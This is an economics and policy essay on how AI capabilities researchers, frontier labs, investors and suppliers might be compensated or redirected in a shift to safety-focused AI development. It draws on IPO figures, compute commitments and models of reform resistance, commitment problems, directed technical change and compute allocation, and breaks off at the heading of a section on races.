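# Giving AI Capabilities Researchers and Labs a Stake in a Shift to Safety

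## What AI developers could lose in a shift to safety

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their staff know more than almost anyone about how these systems behave and fail, so they are obvious candidates to build a stronger field of AI safety. But most of them owe their pay, and often their wealth, to a race to make AI more capable. A reform that slowed the race would cost them money and end some of their careers, so they have a reason to resist it, whatever they think of the risks.

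One way to make a shift to safety worthwhile for AI researchers and labs is to offer them new jobs, payments or a share in whatever comes next. Governments have made similar offers to weapons scientists and coal companies, with mixed results. Whether such an offer could work for AI depends first on what the researchers and labs would be giving up.

### Capabilities, safety and the overlap between them

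*Capabilities research* is work meant to make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. *Safety research* is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and security (keeping intruders from stealing or misusing a model). A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

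Both definitions of research depend on what the work is meant to do, and much work serves both purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on this method because it offered a way to teach a machine goals that are hard to write down. The method also helped turn text predictors into chatbots that customers would pay for, which brought more money into the AI race. A funder who pays for safety research may therefore get capability gains as well, and a lab that wants the funds could relabel a team without changing much of its work.

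Job titles are a poor guide to who profits from the AI race, because a leading safety researcher can have as large a financial stake in a lab's growth as anyone else there. Chris Olah, for example, co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists his holding at about 243 million shares, slightly more than the chief executive's.

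A *safety-centred transition* is a change in rules and spending under which developers delay capability gains until there is evidence that they are safe, and more talent and computing power go to safety research. It goes further than *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without halting it completely. A lab could pace its work without moving anyone into safety research. An *incumbent* is a person or firm whose income, standing or capital depends on the activity that a reform would shrink. The term is not an accusation, since a person can want a slowdown and still stand to lose from it. Lab staff, for example, issued a public statement on pacing in 2026.

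### What each kind of incumbent would lose

A junior researcher might have a year or two of experience in making training runs cheaper, little reputation outside the team, and equity that has barely begun to vest, meaning that most of the shares will become the employee's own only after further service. If capabilities teams shrank, this person would lose the next promotion and the unvested shares. Skills such as writing training code and running experiments probably carry over to safety research fairly well, and a decent job could make up for much of the loss.

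Senior researchers are harder to satisfy. They are valued partly for knowing how to run training on many thousands of chips at once, and only a few employers in the world can use that knowledge. They built their reputations on capability results. In a safety field, some would start behind people ten years younger, without the large team and computing budget they have now. They also tend to hold far more equity.

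Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, shows unusually clearly how much money is at stake. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares, at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, these were worth over $270 billion. The company had about 5,300 employees, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average at more than $40 million. The amounts vary widely. Model-based estimates that Cameron cites place up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 early ones above $100 million, which would leave at least 2,500 of the current staff below $10 million.

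How much an employee could lose depends as much on when they joined as on how much they hold. An early employee with an option at $2.91 would keep a gain of about $46 a share even if the price halved from its first close. A new hire whose award dates from the week of that close would lose half its value. A listing can also allow staff to sell shares they have earned, as Tom's Hardware pointed out when Anthropic first filed. Employees who sell and diversify have much less to lose, as owners, from slower AI development. The buyers of their shares take on that risk and the motive it creates to oppose a slowdown.

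Founders in particular could lose control. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.4 percent of the company by Lichtenberg's estimate, a stake worth roughly $23 billion at the first close. Fore notes that they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to keep the share price high, though the causes they favour would also receive less if it fell. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), their control comes from a single special share, which they hold through a company of their own. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Founders who gave up their position for money would lose their say over how the technology develops, which some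 of them started the company to get.

Investors have only money at stake, so in principle they are the easiest to compensate, but the sums are enormous. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That same month, investors reportedly paid $11 billion for less than 1 percent of OpenAI, and that price was used to value the whole company at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

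A transition would not destroy all of that value, since existing products would still sell, but it is hard to say how much it would destroy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at a yearly rate. Shareholders were therefore paying about 26 times annual revenue, and most of that price depends on growth that has not happened yet. Some of that growth could come from selling today's models to more customers, but a rule that delayed new capabilities would threaten the rest.

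Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could lose orders. They may not lose many if safety research and everyday use keep the machines busy, but they have planned for demand to keep growing. Some suppliers also own shares in their customers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, names Google, the chip designer Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC among the offering's cornerstone investors, who agree beforehand to take a block of shares. A slowdown would hurt both such a company's sales and the value of its stake. Suppliers have little voting power at Anthropic, because its strategic business partners hold mainly non-voting stock, so their influence is more likely to come through contracts.

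### The capital spent and promised

Past spending on data centres affects a company's politics, even though the company cannot recover the money and logically should ignore it when making its next decision. A data centre earns income only while customers want the computing, and its owner will defend that income. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported that the large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion by July 2026.

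Promised spending is larger still. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report for The Next Web, describes a Bloomberg tally of commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes $1.3 trillion in future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year before, and Meta has committed more than $800 billion. The total is a loose measure of AI capital, because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money pays for other things, such as content deals. Even so, the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more cash than their operations bring in.

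The labs have also signed long contracts, but estimates of their size differ. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, gives nearly $901 billion for infrastructure. The three figures probably cover different sets of contracts. Adding any of them to the $3 trillion could count some data centres twice, since a lab may have promised to rent the same ones that a cloud company has promised to build.

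These promises matter for a transition because they are much larger than the money available to meet them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, and the lowest of the three counts is more than three times that. The IPO raised more money, but far too little to close the gap, so the company depends on rising revenue or new investment to pay its future bills. Anthropic therefore has a strong financial reason to keep improving its models, even though it has a legal duty to weigh the public benefit.

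As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems develop their own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators even if other labs didn't, but would pace its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A lab that slows alone loses customers to its rivals, but if the labs slow together, they can keep their ranking and give up only some growth. The loss that any offer has to cover therefore depends on who else slows down.

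### Four kinds of offer

*Redirection* means moving people or assets from the old activity to a new one. *Compensation* means paying incumbents for what they lose through a reform, whether or not they also get a new role. Actual offers take four forms, and some programmes combine them.

The simplest way to redirect a capabilities researcher is through a new job, such as a post in evaluation at similar pay. The job replaces the researcher's salary and uses their skills, but it rarely replaces unvested shares worth millions. The data can partly show how much pay drives such career moves.

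An incumbent can be paid to stop an activity or accept a new rule, and economists have modelled when payment is enough to win its consent. However, the incumbent may keep the money and continue lobbying. Payments also create *moral hazard*, the incentive to do more of a harmful activity because one expects to be paid for stopping. For example, a start-up that expected payments for cancelled training runs would have a reason to plan large ones.

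In a buyout, the payer acquires an asset, such as a data centre or a block of shares, and decides what happens to it. This can be the cleanest way to retire a machine or a mine, but it fits a frontier lab less well. A buyer of every ordinary voting share in Anthropic would pay well over $1 trillion and still hold at most 49.9 percent of the general vote.

An *ownership stake* is a claim on future profits that pays more if the transition succeeds. Ordinary lab shares do not meet this definition, even at a lab with a safety mission, because they pay when the company grows, whether or not its systems are safe. Shares in a firm that sells safety testing would come closer, as would an award that vests only when a lab passes outside audits. It is hard to define success so that an auditor could check it and holders could not meet the definition without making the transition succeed.

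### How to tell whether an offer worked

A programme can attract plenty of takers and still change nothing, so it helps to ask four separate questions of each one:

1. Do incumbents accept the offer?
2. Does their opposition to the reform fall?
3. Does the harmful activity fall?
4. Would it have fallen anyway?

The last question is about *additionality*, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the payment or programme. Suppose a fund pays 100 capabilities researchers $2 million each to move into safety research. Seventy had planned to move anyway, and the labs replace 20 of the other 30. The $200 million has therefore added 30 people to safety research, at about $6.7 million each, and reduced the number working on capabilities by ten, at $20 million each.

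If the payment per person is *c*, the share who would have moved anyway is *a*, and the labs replace a share *r* of those who would not have, then each net departure costs *c* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)). This cost rises steeply as either share approaches one. A lab that had automated its AI research might use computing power to do the work of the people who left, in which case *r* could be very close to one.

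Four sets of evidence bear on these questions. Starting in the 1990s, international science centres in Moscow and Kyiv paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Other grants to Soviet scientists created a natural experiment, in which circumstances sorted people into groups much as a trial would. When military budgets fell after the Cold War, defence firms and their workers had to find civilian customers, merge or leave the business. In coal regions, governments have compensated companies, workers and communities for closures, and researchers have tracked how people there voted. In all four cases, the old activity was already in decline or under heavy pressure when help arrived, whereas AI developers would be considering offers during a boom.

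## When compensation wins consent in economic theory

When a reform creates more value than it destroys, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a limit on AI training is worth 100 to the public and costs a lab's owners 60, in any unit of money. If the public paid the owners more than 60 but less than 100, both sides would be better off. In general, if the winners gain *G* and the losers lose *L*, any transfer *T* with *L* < *T* < *G* benefits everyone. Such deals are less common than this arithmetic would lead one to expect. Arel-Bundock and Pelc observe in a paper on buyouts that losers often block a reform even when the winners would gain more than the losers would lose.

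### Why a possible deal may not happen

Compensation can cost the economy more than the losers receive, because governments raise the money through taxes, which discourage some work and investment. If each unit of revenue costs the economy 1.3 units, the public can afford to pay at most about 77 for a reform worth 100. A deal at 60 would still work, but the deal would fail if owners held out for 80.

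The payer also has to find out how much each incumbent would lose. Suppose the limit needs the consent of two labs, one of which would lose 20 and the other 60. Executives at both claim a loss of 60. A government that cannot tell the two apart has to offer 60 to each, or 120 in total, which is more than the reform is worth. A government that knew the true losses could have made the deal for 80.

Often nobody offers compensation. If a gain of $100 million is spread over 100 million people, each gains a dollar, and few will campaign for that. But owners who stand to lose $60 million will hire lobbyists. *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies* (Bovenberg and Goulder, 2001) gives this as a reason the effects of climate policy on industries may matter more in politics than its effects on households.

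### Researchers who cannot tell whether they will gain

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows how the reform would affect them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, dropped that assumption and found that a majority of voters can reject a reform that would benefit most voters. The voters in their model are rational and risk-neutral, meaning they judge a gamble only by its average payoff.

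Suppose 100 researchers vote on a shift to safety. Forty of them know they will gain 5 each. Among the other 60, 20 will gain 5 and 40 will lose 5, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining 5 and a two-in-three chance of losing 5, an expected loss of 1.67, so they all vote no and the shift fails, 60 to 40. If they had known their own outcomes, the shift would have passed 60 to 40 and left the 100 researchers better off by a total of 100.

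Voters can also make the opposite mistake. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, rescaled here to 100 people, ten know they will gain 30 each. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 30 and 70 will lose 6.7, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 1.5, so everyone votes for a reform that will hurt 70 of them. The 70 soon find out, and they can repeal it at the next vote. But voters who wrongly reject a reform never learn who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo over time.

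The prospect of repeal can stop a reform before it starts. In the two-period version of their model, people must pay to retrain before moving to the growing sector, and some will not pay for a change that may last only one period. A capabilities researcher who expected the next government to reverse a shift to safety would have the same doubt about spending a year learning interpretability.

Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why business groups opposed opening their economies to trade, then became the policy's firmest defenders. Authoritarian governments had imposed such reforms over business opposition in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Their model fits these cases, but so does a simpler account, in which firms defend whatever policy they have adapted to. Ciccone's comment on the article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004),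 develops a version of that account within the same trade model. Reform draws people into activities that benefit from it, and they then vote to keep it, even if, with full knowledge, they would have rejected it beforehand.

Uncertainty can also lead people to accept change. Yamada's *Making Reform and Stability Compatible with Each Other* describes how Japan's old elites did so after the Meiji revolution of 1868. They had already lost their bargaining power, so each could only hope to be among the better-treated members of a fallen class. The same happens in the vote of the 100 researchers if the old jobs are disappearing anyway. If each of the undecided 60 is certain to lose 3 under the status quo, they prefer an expected loss of 1.67 from the change and vote yes. During a boom, however, the old jobs are the safe choice, and AI researchers are much more like the voters who say no.

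### Promises to people who have given up their power

The winners could seemingly win over the 60 undecided researchers easily by promising to compensate every loser in full. Compensating the 40 losers would take 200, so each of the 60 eventual winners would pay 3.33 and keep 1.67. Before the vote, an undecided researcher would then have a one-in-three chance of gaining 1.67 and no chance of losing anything, so all 100 researchers should vote yes.

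After the reform, though, the 60 winners know who they are. They outnumber the 40 losers and can vote to cancel the payments, keeping the full 5 each. If the undecided researchers expect this, they reject the plan at the first vote. Fernandez and Rodrik note in their closing remarks that a transfer scheme may give the later majority a reason to break the agreement. Economists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would benefit from a promise, but the side that makes it will later want to break it, and nobody can stop them.

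In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) use the commitment problem to explain why powerful groups block new technology. Such a group could instead allow the technology and tax the people who profit from it. But the group may also lose its power as a result of the change, and then it could no longer collect the tax.

In their model, a monopolist controls the government and faces a rival with a better technology. Blocking the rival costs *C*. It preserves the monopolist's profits, *M*, and keeps the monopolist in power with probability *q*. If the rival enters, those profits disappear and the chance of staying in power is *s*, which is no higher than *q*. A monopolist who does stay in power can tax the rival and raise *R*. Power also brings other income, *P*, whichever technology is in use. The monopolist blocks the rival when

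(*q* − *s*)*P* + *M* − *sR* > *C*.

Let *P* be 10, *M* 20, *R* 30 and *C* 3. If the monopolist's power is secure, *q* = *s* = 1, so the left side is −10 and the monopolist lets the rival enter. If instead *q* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.5, the left side is 9 and the monopolist blocks the rival. The profits at risk are 20 in both cases, and only the danger of losing power has changed.

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the idea to nineteenth-century Europe, where industry threatened landowners' incomes almost everywhere. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of railway and Germany had 5,856, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and the Russian empire 501. British and German landowners expected to keep their political power and did not block industry. From the 1870s, German landowners used their power to win protection for their crops, in effect compensating themselves. The Russian and Austrian elites resisted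 railways and factories because they feared both would bring political change. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and a comparison of four countries cannot rule out others.

Their later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), qualifies this, arguing that elites are unlikely to block development when they face strong political competition or are firmly entrenched. Elites block development when they face little competition but are in danger of losing power.

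These models describe incumbents who resist a new technology, whereas a frontier lab would be resisting a limit on one. But the concern about later payment still applies, because a lab that disbanded its training teams and gave up its chips would lose much of its influence over the government that had promised to pay. Its owners could reasonably ask for more than their lost profits, or refuse the deal.

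Under a political Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce the result should reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the power. Courts can enforce private bargains, but Acemoglu points out in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem* that no outside agency can force those who hold political power to keep their promises. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the theorem in a laboratory in *The Political Coase Theorem*. More opportunities to make binding commitments led to better outcomes for the group, even when players had to redistribute political power to use them. Laboratory players face small stakes and clear rules, so the experiment supports the logic but doesn't show how large the commitment problem is in real politics.

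Whether a lab could enforce a government's promise would depend on the kind of promise. A court can order a government to honour a signed purchase contract, but it is much less likely to order a future legislature to keep funding safety research. A researcher who changed careers because of that funding would have little protection.

### Paying at once, in instalments or in shares

If the whole sum is paid up front, the incumbent no longer has to trust anyone, but the payer risks the incumbent going back on the deal. A lab's owners could take 60, close a training programme and start a similar one under another name two years later. Payment up front therefore works best when the incumbent, on being paid, immediately gives up something that is hard to rebuild. Closing a mine nearly meets that condition, but a researcher who is paid to stop still knows how to train large models.

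Instalments give the payer more control, since it can stop paying if the incumbent returns to the old activity, but they require the incumbent to trust the payer. Suppose a government offers 10 a year for six years, starting today, to cover a loss of 60. After each payment there is a 20 percent chance that a new government permanently ends the scheme. Ignoring interest, the six payments are worth about 37 on average. To be worth 60, each would have to be 16.3. Less reliable payments have to be larger, which gives the next government more reason to cut them. A fund held by an independent trustee from the start would reduce this risk, but the payer would have to provide all the money upfront.

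Paying in shares can also change the incumbent's interests. Suppose owners give up assets worth 60 for shares that will be worth 120 if the transition succeeds and nothing if it fails. At even odds, the shares are worth 60 on average. A repeal campaign that lowered the chance of success by ten percentage points would cost the owners 12, giving them a reason to oppose it. This resembles the process in Ciccone's comment, except that here the payer creates the new interest on purpose. The effect is weaker if the owners keep old assets that would recover after a repeal, and it is also weak for an employee with a thousandth of the shares, who would lose only 0.012.

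In *Swords into Bank Shares*, Jha argues that reformers in the early United States and Meiji Japan designed financial assets partly to build coalitions for reform. In 1876, Japan's new government replaced the stipends of the samurai, the country's hereditary warriors, with government bonds, which gave the holders a stake in the new state's ability to pay. Jha also notes that financial revolutions came before economic growth in England, the United States and Japan. That sequence alone does not show that the assets won anyone's support.

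Shares do not remove the commitment problem. A government that creates a market for safety testing by requiring tests can later drop the requirement and wipe out the shares' value. Shareholders can lobby against that, and so can people waiting for a government payment, but a company with customers, staff and outside investors usually has more allies. In return, the incumbent has to accept a gamble, and people who dislike risk will want an average payoff above 60 to take it.

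### The case against paying

All of this assumes that compensation is worth offering if it can win consent. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) makes the best-known argument against that assumption, which is that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty investors face. People who expect the government to cover their flood losses build too much on flood plains. Investors who expect payment when the law changes face the same moral hazard, and the damage happens before the reform, perhaps years before.

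For example, suppose a company can spend 100 on a data centre for very large training runs. The centre will earn 180 if the government allows such runs and nothing if it bans them, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Average earnings are 90, so the company should not build. Now suppose the company expects the government to refund half the cost after a ban. The average return rises by 25 to 115, so the company builds. If the ban comes, the public pays 50 towards a data centre that would not have been built without the expected refund.

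Investors can handle the risk in other ways. They can spread their money across many companies or, in principle, buy insurance, which would cost more for a more exposed project. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, Kaplow builds a formal model in which government relief is inefficient even when private insurance also suffers from moral hazard. The argument is strongest for diversified shareholders and weaker for an employee whose salary, savings and professional reputation all depend on one lab, because nobody sells insurance against the decline of a research field.

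Kaplow takes the argument further than most governments would. If a product was always harmful but regulators discovered this late, efficiency may require penalizing producers for harm done before the new rule, so that they have a reason to investigate dangers early. On that view, a lab that had caused serious harm might owe money when the rules changed, while its owners were asking for compensation.

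Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, notes that the basic analysis assumes that the reform is good and that compensation does not affect whether it passes. If the reform is bad, a payment or delay that weakens its effects may do good.

Trebilcock's work casts doubt on the assumption that a reform will pass without compensation. The extract from his book *Dealing with Losers* in Policy Options (2014) describes seven case studies meant to show how important it is to help specific groups of losers if a reform is to be politically possible. If a reform can't pass without compensation, refusing to pay saves nothing. Suppose a reform is worth 100 and has a 20 percent chance of passing without payments and a 70 percent chance with them. If the expectation of payment causes 20 worth of wasteful investment, the expected value is 50 with compensation and 20 without it. If payments raised the chance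 of passing to only 30 percent, the expected value with compensation would be 10, and refusing to pay would be better. The choice therefore depends on how much payment improves the odds, which can't be derived from economic theory.

In Trebilcock's account, reform does not always need the losers' consent. He points out that privatisation, deregulation and new environmental and safety rules spread widely from the 1980s, often against the opposition of concentrated interests. He thinks leaders can succeed by combining help for losers with arguments that appeal to the public's values. The spread of these policies supports some optimism about reform, but it also means that some losers who received help could have been overruled without it.

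A different reply, from Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change*, is that people who obeyed the old rule have often already prevented much of the harm, so the cost of making them switch should be weighed against only the further reduction in harm. Suppose a factory's existing filter stops 80 units of harm and a new model would stop 90. If replacing the filter costs 15, the factory should keep it, because the new one would stop only 10 more units. A new factory should still install the better model. Shavell concludes that the law should sometimes let existing operators follow the old rule, an exemption called *grandfathering*. This argument supports exempting a lab that has already spent money on precautions, but gives little support for exempting one whose main investment is in the activity that the reform restricts.

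A *cut-off date* can limit moral hazard while still paying some of the losers. The government compensates only for investments made before a set date, so anyone who builds afterwards bears the full risk. In the data centre example, the average return falls back to 90 and the company does not build. For researchers, the equivalent is to exclude people who joined a capabilities team after the date, since some might otherwise take such jobs to qualify for a payment.

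The cutoff date has to fall before people expect the scheme. A government that announced in January that it would pay for anything built by December would start a construction boom. Even a past date fails if investors guessed that a scheme was coming, and public discussion of AI buyouts has already given them a basis for guessing. Paying once may also lead investors in the next risky technology to expect the same treatment. Officials can promise not to repeat the offer, but as Kaplow argues, people eventually ignore such promises if governments keep breaking them.

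### How little it might take to protect profits

The payment needed to compensate fossil fuel companies was surprisingly small in one economic study. Bovenberg and Goulder built a computer model of the United States economy with 13 industries and a tax of $25 per ton of carbon, which works in the model like a limit on emissions with tradable permits. The government can sell the permits or give some away, and the economists calculated how many it would have to give fossil fuel companies to keep their shares from losing value.

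When the government sold every permit, coal companies' combined share value fell by $4.9 billion, from $17.6 billion to $12.7 billion. The permits for coal were worth about $119 billion over time. Giving the companies only 4.3 percent of them, worth about $5.1 billion after tax, made up for the whole loss. Oil and gas companies lost $9.5 billion and needed 15 percent of their permits to make up for it.

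The share is so small because the limit raises prices. Fewer permits mean less coal on the market, and buyers with few substitutes pay more for what remains. In the model, coal companies passed more than 90 percent of the tax on to their customers even in the short run. Most of the permits' value comes from those customers, so it far exceeds the companies' losses. When the government in the model gave away every permit, the value of coal shares rose to about eleven times its original level.

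The same mechanism makes it easy to pay too much. An industry might ask for a refund of every dollar it pays in carbon tax, but this could leave its owners much better off than they were before the tax. Bovenberg and Goulder found that lump-sum refunds on this basis would raise the value of coal shares more than fortyfold. A payer should therefore base compensation on what a company's owners would lose after prices adjust, not on the bills the company receives.

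Protecting the fuel companies cost the wider economy little. If the government sold all the permits and used the revenue to cut personal income taxes, the policy cost about $60 per ton of emissions avoided. The cost rose to about $64 if the government gave away just enough permits to protect the coal, oil and gas companies, and to $95 if it gave away every permit, because it had less revenue to cut other taxes.

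The share of free permits for coal stayed between about 3 and 7 percent when the economists changed the model's main parameters one at a time. They doubled and halved how easily users could replace one kind of input with another, and they varied the size of the tax and the cost of adjusting equipment. The result is therefore fairly stable within the model. But these tests did not change the model's basic structure, and several features of that structure help keep the share low.

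One is protection from outside competition, which comes from applying the tax to imported fuel but not to exports. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Ruud de Mooij argued that without this arrangement companies could hardly raise their prices, and the share of free permits would have to be much higher. He also noted that the extra profits last only if new companies cannot enter and claim free permits. Bovenberg and Goulder tie the permits to existing equipment, which works like a cut-off date because building more earns nothing extra.

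The model also treats the policy as a surprise, so it leaves out the early overinvestment that worries Kaplow. It assumes companies compete fully before the limit takes effect. If they already had the power to keep prices high, the limit would add less to their profits. Workers in the model move between industries at no cost, so they need no compensation. Electricity companies and oil refineries receive no free permits, and their shares lose about 5 percent of their value.

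An AI limit would only partly fit this pattern. If the government rationed computing power for large training runs and gave some permits to existing labs, scarcity could raise the price of the best models and cover part of the labs' losses. But customers who could switch to foreign models or free downloadable ones would keep prices down. Companies could also still sell unlimited use of their existing models, so a limit on training might not create scarcity at all. Labs would mostly lose future growth, whereas the coal companies were losing income from a product they already sold. The 4.3 percent figure is therefore no guide to what labs would need, though the method of comparing lost share value with the value of the permits could work for them too.

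### What a payoff leaves out

These models all represent an incumbent as a set of payoffs. Founders may care more about control than money, and a researcher may believe that faster progress will save lives. An economist can assign a number to such motives, but the models provide no way to find that number. Bovenberg and Goulder themselves warn that protecting energy companies' profits may not be enough to make a climate policy politically possible.

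The models also simplify who decides. AI researchers do not hold a binding vote on policy, although Fernandez and Rodrik say their argument works equally well when a typical interest group makes the choice. More seriously, most of the models treat incumbents as one group bargaining with a government or the public, and leave out the rivalry between labs, which models of races cover. A theory that equates restored profits with consent also cannot show whether a company will stop lobbying once it has been paid. Answering that question requires evidence from real payments, such as those governments made to coal companies.

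## Models of research choice and of races with shared prizes

Models of how researchers choose a field and how careful labs are when they compete suggest different remedies. If researchers choose fields for profit, a subsidy can make safety work more attractive. Shared ownership can help if labs cut corners because only the winner gets paid, since it reduces how much a lab gains by winning.

### How profit draws researchers into a field

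*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models a fixed number of scientists who choose between clean and dirty technology. At the start of each period, every scientist picks the sector with the higher expected profit and has a set chance of improving a machine there. A success raises the machine's quality by a fixed percentage and earns the scientist a one-period patent.

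Scientists build on earlier work, so a success is worth more in the more advanced sector. If buyers can easily switch between clean and dirty products, that sector also employs more workers, who need more machines. But the less advanced sector's output is scarcer and sells for more, which raises the value of a success there.

The balance depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, *ε*, which measures how readily buyers switch between the two products when relative prices change. Let *a* be the level of clean technology divided by the level of dirty technology. If success is equally likely in both sectors, clean research is roughly *a*^*b* times as profitable as dirty research, where *b* = (1 − *α*)(*ε* − 1) and *α* measures how much production relies on machines rather than labour. When *ε* is above 1, the products are substitutes and *b* is positive, so the more advanced sector attracts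 the scientists. Their work extends that sector's lead, so it attracts them again in the next period.

Suppose *α* is one-third and *ε* is 4, so that *b* is 2, and clean technology is half as advanced as dirty. Clean research is then only about a quarter as profitable, and all scientists work on dirty technology. A government could move them to clean technology with a subsidy that more than quadrupled the profit from clean research. If each period of research improves a technology by 10 percent, clean technology takes the lead after eight periods, and scientists stay with it when the subsidy ends. If the government waits five periods while dirty technology improves, the subsidy has to raise clean profits more than tenfold and last 13 periods. A tax on dirty profits would redirect the scientists just as well.

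Moving every scientist out of the dirty sector does not always stop the harm. With the same *α* and an *ε* between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing anyway, because clean progress makes dirty output relatively scarce and raises its price. Permanent regulation is then necessary. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy includes a tax on current emissions even when a temporary subsidy is enough to prevent disaster. The AI equivalent would be to pay for safety research and also limit dangerous uses of existing models.

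The subsidy fails for a different reason when *ε* is below 1. The products are then complements, meaning producers need both, and the lagging field pays better. Scientists move into it until it catches up, then divide between the two fields in fixed proportions. A temporary subsidy does not change that long-run division.

Like the dirty sector in the model, capabilities research has more earlier results to build on and a much larger market than safety research. The model probably understates what it would take to move an established AI researcher, because it assumes scientists lose nothing by switching fields. It also fixes the number of scientists, so each one who joins the clean sector leaves the dirty sector with one fewer, whereas a lab might replace the people it lost.

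### Whether safety can replace capability

Most safety research is closer to a complement of capability than a substitute for it. A customer who wants software written cannot use an interpretability tool instead, the way a customer who wants electricity can use solar power instead of coal. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one reason a lab might pay for safety research unprompted. Businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one, and competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's investment in safety. As this market grows, it should draw researchers into safety without a subsidy. But businesses pay to avoid their own losses, so they have less reason to pay for preventing a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

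In the climate model, if clean and dirty inputs are complements, only an end to economic growth can prevent disaster. This conclusion doesn't carry over to AI, because clean research in the model never makes dirty production cleaner, whereas safety research can make a capable system less dangerous.

The closest match to clean energy would be a safer way of building equally capable systems. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a fixed pool of scientists choosing between two such designs, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Gans finds a reason for a regulator to move scientists away from the neglected design, even though developing it could serve as insurance. Suppose each step of progress is worth 10 and the harm, if it exists, subtracts 15. A design that proves harmful is not worth keeping after one step, but after two steps it has a net value of 5.

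That argument is weak for catastrophic risks. In the basic version of Gans's model, the harm does not grow as the technology improves, whereas more capable AI systems could do more damage. People in the model also discover the harm only by using the technology, which is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm.

Safety and capability also compete for staff and computing power. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes the common view that safety work is an "alignment tax" on the speed of development. Yet safety research can benefit from past capability gains, because researchers need capable systems to study. Faster gains can still harm it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that researchers need these systems but points out that if labs replace them twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each one.

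Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a lab divides its computing power instead of its people, which suits labs that are automating their research. The lab starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. In a scenario that assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51 percent without delaying any capability. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the reduction is only illustrative.

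The model is more useful for showing what a funder needs to know. A regulator who has to fix the allocation in advance could face a catastrophe risk 5.9 percentage points higher than one who knew how safety research works. Knowing whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that gap, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not narrow it. Labs do not yet keep the records needed to answer this. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing goes to safety relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

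Such spillovers can make a subsidy harmful. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a broker that would arrange cooperation between labs and spend its fees on alignment research. In the model, if too much of that research also improves capability, each additional deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety.

### Races in which care costs the lead

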